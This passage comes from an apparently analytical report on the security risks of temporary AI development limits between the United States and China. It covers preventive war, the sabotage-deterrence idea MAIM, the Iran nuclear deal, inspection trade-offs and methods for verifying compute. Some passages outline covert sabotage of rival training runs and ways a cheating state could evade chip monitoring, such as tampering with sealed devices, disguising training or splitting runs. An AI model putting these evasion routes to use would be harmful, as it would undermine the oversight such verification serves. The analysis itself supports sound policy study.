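So far, both countries have known when the shift in power will come. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied shifts that a state creates by arming. If its rival can see the arming, peace holds, because the threat of attack deters the state from trying. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength once it is too late to stop. The rival knows this and may attack without proof that the state is arming. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is that the country attacked was not arming at all. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

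The same danger exists under a limit on AI. Suppose that during a twenty-year limit, the declining country suspects its rival will secretly break out this year. A breakout would cut the declining country's chance of winning from 60 to 30 percent, and without one the balance of power would stay the same. With the earlier numbers, the declining country attacks if it thinks a breakout is more than 42 percent likely. At 45 percent, it would attack even though its suspicion would be wrong more often than right.

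Inspection can calm this fear, but it can also show an attacker what to hit. Suppose the declining country puts the chance of a secret breakout at 40 percent, just low enough for it to wait. If inspectors who would detect a real project 80 percent of the time find nothing, its estimate falls to 12 percent. If they would detect one only 30 percent of the time, it falls only to 32 percent. Either way, the inspectors learn where the rival's data centres are, which raises the declining country's chance of winning a war from 60 to 70 percent. It will now attack if it thinks a breakout is more than about 30 percent likely, so it attacks after the weaker inspections, even though it would have waited without any. States also resist inspection partly because they fear giving away such secrets.

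Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when each side can misjudge the other. She thinks a faster and more open race might therefore be more stable. If she is right, a pause prolongs the dangerous period. Her argument is stronger against a limit that both governments sign but cannot check than against a pause with good inspection, which would provide the openness she wants.

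### RAND's framework for attacks over AI

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have applied preventive war theory to AGI. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes their four variables from a later version of the work (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). The variables are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of preventive action would work, what a state would lose by taking such action, and whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. The last variable includes the fear that a stronger rival would make intolerable demands without going to war.

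Leaders are most likely to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country to build it to keep its lead. An attack is less likely if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a state that is behind can then hope to catch up.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. These are judgements about a technology that does not yet exist, so they are a better guide to which danger is greater than to how large either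 one is.

A plausible reason for the second finding is that a country that already has AGI can use it to attack more easily, while a country without it must attack before it knows whether its rival will succeed. If so, the risk of attack may be highest shortly after a temporary limit ends. If the limit had let the follower catch up, the two countries would be weeks apart in an accelerated race. The first to build AGI would expect to lose its monopoly almost immediately, so it would have a strong reason to disable its rival's data centres before then.

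A limit could also affect the other variables. Years of contact and inspection might persuade leaders that conflict is avoidable, but gathering most of the world's AI chips in a few declared sites would make an attack more effective. To reduce that vulnerability, RAND proposes dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare capacity. In the worked example, measures that raised the cost of an attack from 10 points to 30 would prevent one even without a limit. But dispersed and protected sites are harder to inspect, so a treaty would have to trade protection from attack against ease of inspection.

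Clark argues that leaders who take powerful AI seriously are the ones most likely to attack to stop it. A government will probably not accept a binding limit unless it believes AI could be overwhelmingly powerful, so campaigning for a limit spreads the belief that makes preventive attack attractive. Advocates can reduce this danger by stressing the risk that nobody could control such a system, but that may not help if a government also thinks its rival is reckless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, add that preventive war is especially plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others.

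A declining state that fears losing could also gamble on an unsafe system instead of attacking, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a similar warning about AGI. Governments might prefer that gamble to bombing a nuclear power, and a limit that expired suddenly would encourage it too.

### Would AI really shift the balance?

Fearon now doubts that AI would create the kind of shift in power his theory of preventive war requires, at least between states with nuclear weapons. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI could cancel the effect of those weapons only by making possible either a disarming first strike or an almost perfect defence.

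A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably calculate the odds of success, because there would be no data from real attempts. The defender could also add decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

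A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. It could smuggle small devices into a rival country or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

If nuclear weapons still deter attack, a large economic lead does not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. AI might make a country stronger in a conventional war without helping it much in a nuclear crisis.

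In the worked example, this means a smaller shift in power and a more destructive war. If the AI system cut the declining country's chance of winning only from 60 to 50 percent, the country would lose 9.5 points, less than the 12 needed to justify an attack. Fearon concludes that there is little case for intense arms racing or pre-emptive strikes against a rival's AI programme. By the same reasoning, a limit is less necessary to prevent war, and its expiry is less likely to cause one.

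The argument has several gaps. Mueller points out that a mistaken fear of losing one's nuclear deterrent could provoke an attack as surely as a justified one. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a time, and that restoring them would create other dangers. He also sees more risk in a crisis, when each side fears that the other will strike first. AI might give one side an advantage in a conventional fight over territory such as Taiwan. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against humans on their own initiative. A government that feared a rival would lose control of its AI would find no reassurance in his chapter, because the government's nuclear weapons would not deter the AI.

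China may have another reason to be less interested in attack than the theory assumes. Mueller suggests that Beijing could let American companies reach AGI first, then copy what they did and try to put it to better use. China would need to spy on American laboratories to do this, so damaging them would be counterproductive.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rather keep the threat of attack as a deterrent than remove it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid to dominate through AI. Because every state expects this, none makes the bid. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could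 destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

A rival might start by covertly degrading a training run or corrupting a model, then move on to open cyberattacks, and in the extreme case destroy data centres or parts of the chip supply chain. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the position of the great powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats MAIM as a possible default, and says it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

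Critics doubt that this would be stable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued against it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, and Mazarr developed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat to do so is not credible. AI development has no obvious point at which a rival should strike, and intelligence would rarely be good enough to identify one. A state might also speed up in the hope of finishing before anyone could stop it. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other and be ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

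Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because MAIM would keep the peace by having both sides prepare to strike first, while mutual assured destruction kept it because neither side could gain from doing so.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied to their critics that deterrence can work with imperfect intelligence and somewhat unclear red lines. The strategy includes making the steps of escalation clearer and building data centres away from cities. The objection about hundreds of targets is also weaker if covert sabotage of one large training run would be enough. But sabotage that is smaller and easier to deny is also less of a threat, and so less likely to make a government give up a project it considers vital.

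A binding limit could repair some of MAIM's weaknesses by defining a threshold and sending inspectors, who would provide some of the missing information. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, also distinguishes a threat of force against a state that has broken an agreed standard from a plan for a pre-emptive strike. The two may look alike, but the threat refers to a rule that both sides know. He would reserve such threats for extreme cases, after trade penalties and the loss of access to chips. When a temporary limit expires, though, so does the threshold. The two governments would still have plans for sabotage and good knowledge of each other's data centres, but no agreed rule about when to use them.

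Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and protect their own infrastructure. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so that no single moment offers a decisive advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and explicitly does not try to restrict the pace of development. Both plans reduce the gains from an attack, but neither tries to slow the race. They would suit gradual progress better than the sudden burst that might follow a long pause if compute kept growing. In a sudden burst, a government would have little time to find out whether its defences worked.

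### The Iran nuclear deal

The closest precedent for a temporary limit meant to head off a preventive attack is the 2015 agreement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Unlike an AI limit between rival states, it had only one side, Iran, accept caps, in return for relief from sanctions. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Israel, the country most likely to attack, was not a party.

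The deal aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer. Iran agreed to cut its working enrichment centrifuges to 5,060 for ten years. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Some inspections would continue for twenty or twenty-five years, and Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. The limits took effect in January 2016, so the centrifuge cap would have ended in January 2026 and the enrichment and stockpile caps in January 2031.

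Critics called these end dates sunsets. In April 2015, President Obama conceded that by years 13 to 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges and a breakout time of almost zero. The table combines his remark with American officials' estimates for other periods.

| Period | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2 to 3 months |
| While all parties observed the deal | About 12 months |
| Early 2023, after the deal had broken down | About 12 days |
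| Years 13 to 15, if the deal had lasted | Almost zero |

The Iran nuclear deal seems to have reduced the use of force while it lasted. Before the deal, the United States and Israel had carried out cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and assassins had killed several of its scientists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the cyberattacks as a precedent for sabotage of AI. No comparable attack on Iran's programme became public between January 2016 and May 2018. The comparison is imperfect because the killings had already stopped in 2012. They resumed in November 2020 with the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the programme's leading scientist, and explosions damaged the enrichment site at Natanz in 2020 and 2021.

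President Trump withdrew from the deal on May 8, 2018, although International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the caps. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which is most of the way to weapons grade, and reduced inspectors' access. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level.

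Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, the day after the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have built a weapon within months, but in March the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building one. Debs and Monteiro's theory would predict such an attack, made on disputed evidence against a state whose work had become harder to see. Attacking had also become less risky because in 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences.

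The American exit from the deal did more than the sunset dates to bring about these strikes. If the deal had survived, the centrifuge cap would still have had seven months left in June 2025, and the caps on enrichment and stocks would have had more than five years. Iran would have had at most 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, under inspection. Israel might still have worried about the caps expiring in 2026 and 2031, but waiting would have been much less risky.

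The sunset dates nevertheless helped cause the exit. Trump called them unacceptable, and the press reported in May 2018 that talks with European governments about a supplementary agreement had failed over whether limits on Iran's fuel production should continue after 2030. The exit resembles a preventive attack by economic means. The United States expected to be in a weaker position when the caps ended, so it used its strength early, hoping that sanctions would force Iran to accept a better deal. This ended the period of safety more than seven years before the first main cap was due to expire. But Trump had also campaigned against the deal and had other complaints, including Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad, so he might have left even a permanent deal.

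Under a UN resolution, a party to the Iran nuclear deal could restore the old UN sanctions if Iran broke its commitments, but only until October 18, 2025. That deadline directly prompted Britain, France and Germany to begin the thirty-day process on August 28, and the sanctions returned a month later. If the right to penalise a violator of an AI agreement lapsed on the same day as the limit, each government would have a similar reason to use that right before it lapsed, even if the evidence of a violation was doubtful.

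## Whether a breach can be detected and answered in time

A limit deters cheating only if the other side would notice a breach early and respond in a way the cheater wants to avoid. Suppose a hidden project needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead. Inspectors take four months to find it, experts take two to rule out an innocent explanation, the government takes two to agree on a response, and its laboratories take three to restart. The response comes after 11 months, with one month to spare. If growing compute had cut the project's time to six months, roughly what Gan's model gives after a two-year pause, the same response would come five months too late.

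Inspectors with more access would find the project sooner. But governments have rarely given foreign inspectors much access, sometimes for reasons other than hiding a violation.

### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states seldom agree to arms control, because a state can show that it is complying by allowing inspections. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where a base is weak or how many weapons it holds. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the peace.

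This example simplifies their model by ignoring that states discount future gains. Two states share benefits worth 100 points. A war now would destroy 20 of them, leaving 50 for the state that monitors and 30 for the state that might arm. If the second state armed in secret, it could expect 90. Each year it tries, it loses 2 points and has a 20 percent chance of success.

Compared with a war now, a year's attempt is worth 0.2 × 60 − 2, or 10 points. Peace saves the 20 points that war would destroy, and the monitoring state can offer up to all of them as a reward for compliance. The other state forfeits that reward if it succeeds in arming, which soon becomes known, or if it fails and the monitors catch it. If t is the chance that they catch a failed attempt, the state complies when

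(0.2 + 0.8t) × 20 ≥ 10

so t must be at least 37.5 percent.

Satellites and spies may provide that chance of detection. If not, the inspected state has to admit inspectors. Suppose the inspectors' findings would shift 6 points from the inspected state to the monitoring state in a war. The monitoring state would then need at least 56 points to keep the peace. That leaves less to reward compliance, so the required chance of detection rises to 45 percent. The inspected state could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 − 2, or 40 points. Together the two states need at least 96 of the 100 points, so an agreement is possible. If inspection shifted 15 points instead, they would need at least 105, and no agreement could satisfy both.

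Coe and Vaynman find that without this side effect, some level of inspection always works, however tempting it is to cheat. They treat the budget for inspectors as negligible, whereas in Gan's model the cost of monitoring eventually ends cooperation.

The theory was tested on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are but doesn't measure how much the states would have saved if inspection had been safer.

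Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because nobody could build one unnoticed. Talks on armies and air forces failed. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so only inspectors could have checked whether a country was keeping to a limit, and Britain feared inspections would reveal how low its military stocks were. France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

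The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sensitive plants. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

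### Technologies that inspectors cannot tell apart

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain this with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how much else an inspector might learn. They assessed 24 weapons technologies, and the table shows some of their findings.

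| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from 1970: agreed limits | Warships: agreed limits, checked mostly from outside |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear material: agreed limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites from 1970: almost no agreed limits |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" because detecting a violation there requires close inspection, which reveals too much. The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

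A technology can move from one cell to another. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that military missiles had also become easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union had moved them from launch pads like those of its space rockets into underground silos. The two explanations are compatible, since better images help only if military missiles look different from space rockets. Spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

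AI as a whole seems to belong in the dead zone. Lamberth and Scharre compare it with electricity and the internal combustion engine in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and the same model can serve a bank or an army. A data centre may also contain the secrets of hundreds of companies. But Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors and other components out of their data, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. Their findings therefore do not directly cover a treaty on AI chips.

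Negotiators can also limit something easier to monitor than AI as a whole. Factories for advanced chips are few, large and specialised, which makes them more like uranium enrichment plants than like software. Governments could confine large training runs to data centres that do nothing else, so that inspectors would learn less about customers and armed forces. The theory was not developed from this case, but applying it here suggests that the way the industry is organised matters as much as the skill of the inspectors.

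### The checks available for AI

The simplest checks count chips. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make the advanced ones, so production and sales records show roughly how many exist and who first bought them. Scher and colleagues base their draft on tracking chips for this reason. Astral Codex Ten explains that under Plan A, factories would send chips only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they did. These records can fail if smugglers or shell companies move chips, a factory underreports its output, or a government diverts chips before the treaty starts. By late 2026 companies had sales records and the United States licensed some exports, but joint audits were only a proposal.

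Methods for finding data centres are further along. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate the power, compute and cost of the world's largest AI data centres, and publishes the results. It also searches other local legal documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. This approach was in regular use by late 2026. Epoch's researchers estimate a site's power by counting and measuring its cooling fans, but TechSpot reports that the result can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed. A site with far more chips than its owner declared might therefore look normal from above. Small sites, underground sites and chips inside ordinary industrial buildings are even harder to detect. Governments have better satellites than a nonprofit, but Americans will find fewer public permits in China.

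Records and images don't show what the chips are doing. To find out, inspectors could measure the traffic between chips. Chips training a large model together must keep exchanging updates, so they need to communicate more than chips answering separate questions. Inspectors could also rerun recorded samples of the work to check whether the declared program gives the declared result. A sealed device could run these checks and report only whether the work was permitted, much as the INF sensor did for missiles. A cheat might tamper with the device, disguise training as ordinary use, or split a run into pieces that look harmless.

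Experts disagree about how soon such checks could be ready. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, researchers are developing components and pilots of verification systems that might prove, for example, that a group of chips is only running models and not training them. Astral Codex Ten puts the technology for Plan A one to two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some agreements would need only existing hardware. Baker's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more cautious. He describes six layers of verification and says that states could not be confident in them without significant progress on a list of research problems. By late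 2026, these checks were being tested, but no two rival states were using them on each other.

A treaty that restricts research would need inspectors inside laboratories, who could look for work on banned methods and test whether a model in training had crossed an agreed threshold. A small team could evade them by keeping its best ideas off the company's computers. Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express) that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. But Chinese rules do not give an outside evaluator a continuing place in the laboratory, and Amodei's plan for one is not law in the United States. Inspection by a foreign rival is only a proposal in both countries.

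Intelligence services and whistleblowers can reveal what inspectors are not shown. The American government learned of much of Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Such leaks are least likely when the staff is small, loyal and frightened, and false informants can mislead the people they inform. Spying needs no treaty and was certainly in use, but protection for whistleblowers was less advanced. The United Nations (2025) lists such protection among the ways to verify claims about frontier AI and warns that companies' self-reports cannot replace outside checks. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still urging Congress to legislate it.

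Spies and informants would probably help China more than the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, and during the Cold War this difference led the United States to ask for inspections that the Soviet Union resisted. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would take a greater risk than an American one, so Washington would again need inspectors more than Beijing would.

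Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose that in a given year, chip records have a 20 percent chance of exposing a hidden project, satellite images 15 percent, and spies and whistleblowers 10 percent each. The chance that the project escapes all four is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 55 percent. That leaves a 45 percent chance of detection, which would be just enough in the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model. This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but a government that plans its deception well will try to make them fail together. The calculation leaves out devices inside declared data centres because they cannot monitor undeclared chips.

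Researchers from both sides have begun to work on these problems together. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other country can check. It discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which roughly correspond to people with access, technical evidence and hardware checks. It also considers how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust, since each would suspect a device that only the other had built. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

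The paper describes possibilities for cooperation and is not an agreement between governments, but it shows that some Chinese experts regard verification as more than an American demand. Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in his own country's terms in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, doubts in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Beijing will go along. He thinks China may see plans like Plan A as a covert way to contain it, and notes that it seems to be building towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

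### How fast a hidden project could go

Plan A is meant to work even if some chips go undetected. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In the scenario branch where China cheats, the hidden project has the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with the equivalent of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

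The project therefore has one in 400 of the world's chips. About half of the world's chips are used for AI research and development, so the project has 1/200 of the compute used for official research. Its research need not be 200 times slower, though. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, which would give the project about 1/14 of the official speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, which would imply about 1/41 of the official speed.

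The next table shows how long the project would take to do what all official research could do in one year at full speed, if the number of hidden chips stays the same and no discoveries leak.

| Hidden chips | Share of the world's chips | Years needed on Gan's assumption | Years needed on the AI Futures Project's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1 percent | 22 | 77 |
| 500,000 | 0.25 percent | 14 | 41 |
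| 1.5 million | 0.75 percent | 8 | 19 |
| 3 million | 1.5 percent | 6 | 12 |

The rows cover most of the group's uncertainty. The group gives an 80 percent chance that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute if China began a year before the deal and the United States enforced its side competently. The 1.5 percent that Plan A writes off is therefore a fairly pessimistic figure.

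Even so, the estimate of "more than a decade" is less certain than it seems. Official laboratories duplicate much of one another's work, so it may be fairer to compare the project with the leading one alone. If that laboratory had a fifth of the research chips, or 20 million, it would have 40 times as many as a project with 500,000. The project would then need about 6 years on Gan's assumption, or 13 on the group's, to do what that laboratory could do in one. Leaks would also help the project, and if published research supplied half of what it needed, those times would fall by half.

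A hidden project also has less left to do if it begins with AI that can already do most AI research, so the AI Futures Project wants the agreement to start well before that stage. The group expects reliable lie detectors and better monitoring to expose any hidden project by 2040, but the two governments could not count on either when they signed.

The danger from the hidden chips also depends on what everyone else is allowed to keep. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons change the balance much less. Plan A leaves both countries with huge stocks of chips and advanced models, so 500,000 hidden chips would give China little immediate advantage. If both countries had dismantled their AI industries, a project of that size might be the most powerful in the world. A stricter limit would slow official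 progress more but require better inspections.

### What happens after a breach is found

The most direct response to a breach is to restart the restricted work. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that states keep to arms agreements more because they fear retaliation in kind than because of the agreements' legal status. They cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. For the threat of restarting to work, a government must keep staff, chips and plans ready. These preparations would also let it break out of the limits faster, so they look to the other side like a plan to cheat.

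Restarting is also too large a penalty for a small offence. If a laboratory trains a model with 10 percent more compute than the treaty allows, the other government is unlikely to abandon the whole agreement, and both sides know it. A series of small breaches could then add up to a large one. Governments would need smaller penalties they would be willing to use, such as extra inspections or a temporary cut in the violator's compute allowance.

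Sanctions are one possible response, but they act slowly and hurt the country that imposes them. In a dispute over AI, the obvious sanction is to cut off chips. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten. The threat would deter China more if the treaty first gave China access that it could lose.

Plan A's joint control of the chip supply would allow a violator to be cut off from new chips. Suppose each country's stock normally doubles every year. A violator that receives no new chips would have half the stock it would otherwise have had after one year, and a quarter after two. The chips it already has would keep working, so the penalty does little against a breakout that takes six months. The penalty also depends on where the factories are, because a government could expel the auditors from a factory on its own territory and keep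 the output. That would at least be an unmistakable breach, so the other side would not have to spend months interpreting it.

A faster method would be to build chips that stop working unless both governments keep renewing a licence. A government could then respond to a breach within days, but it could also use an unrelated dispute to threaten to shut down much of its rival's economy. Few governments would accept that risk, for the same reason they resist intrusive inspections. Military attack remains the last resort, and it carries the same dangers as a threat of sabotage.

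Any response also requires the two sides to agree on what counts as a breach. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of" helping their companies compete. Kimmel calls the deal short-lived and unenforceable, because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A limit on the size of a training run would be easier to enforce than a ban on research intended to lead to superintelligence.

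### False alarms

Inspectors can also report breaches that did not happen. Coe and Vaynman leave these errors out of their model, but note that a high rate of them makes an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the rival is cheating. The inspection system raises an alarm in 80 percent of the years when the rival is cheating and in 10 percent of the years when it is not. Over 1,000 years, the system would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70 percent of alarms would be false. If each government restarted its programme after any alarm, an agreement that the rival kept would have a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years.

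If both governments wait to act until a second, independent check of equal accuracy confirms the alarm, the system catches only 64 percent of cheating. But the chance of a false alarm falls to 1 percent a year, and an agreement that both sides keep has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years. The second check also takes time, and when the response window is short, a government may feel it has to act on the first alarm. A growing compute overhang therefore makes both mistakes and breakouts more dangerous.

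Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces and at the security office that hid weapons work and protected Saddam Hussein. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Coe and Vaynman argue that American officials took this obstruction as evidence of weapons when it came from his fear for his own safety, and that the mistake contributed to the invasion of 2003. A government that kept inspectors out of a military data centre to protect its war plans would look much like one hiding a training run there.

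Accidental breaches are another danger. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre recount that in August 1940, German bombers went off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz, ending the restraint. An AI company could similarly break a limit through carelessness or without its government's knowledge, and the other side would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

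A government can explain an accident only if its rival will listen. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports doubts about whether the two countries would effectively use the planned channel for AI incidents.

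Poor verification can restart a race even when inspectors find no violations. In the assurance game with c = 30, a country holds back only if it is more than 53 percent sure that its rival is doing the same. If it starts at 50 percent and inspectors who would catch 80 percent of violations find none, its confidence rises to 83 percent and it holds back. If the inspectors would catch only 10 percent, a clean report raises its confidence from 50 percent to just under 53 percent, so it races even though its rival may be complying.

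Less ambitious forms of openness might help before any limit exists. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that some of the pressure to race would ease if the United States and China knew more about each other's safety practices. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) similarly argues that each side should see enough to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. There is plenty of room for more openness. The newspaper cites the research group Concordia AI's finding that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any model released in the past year.
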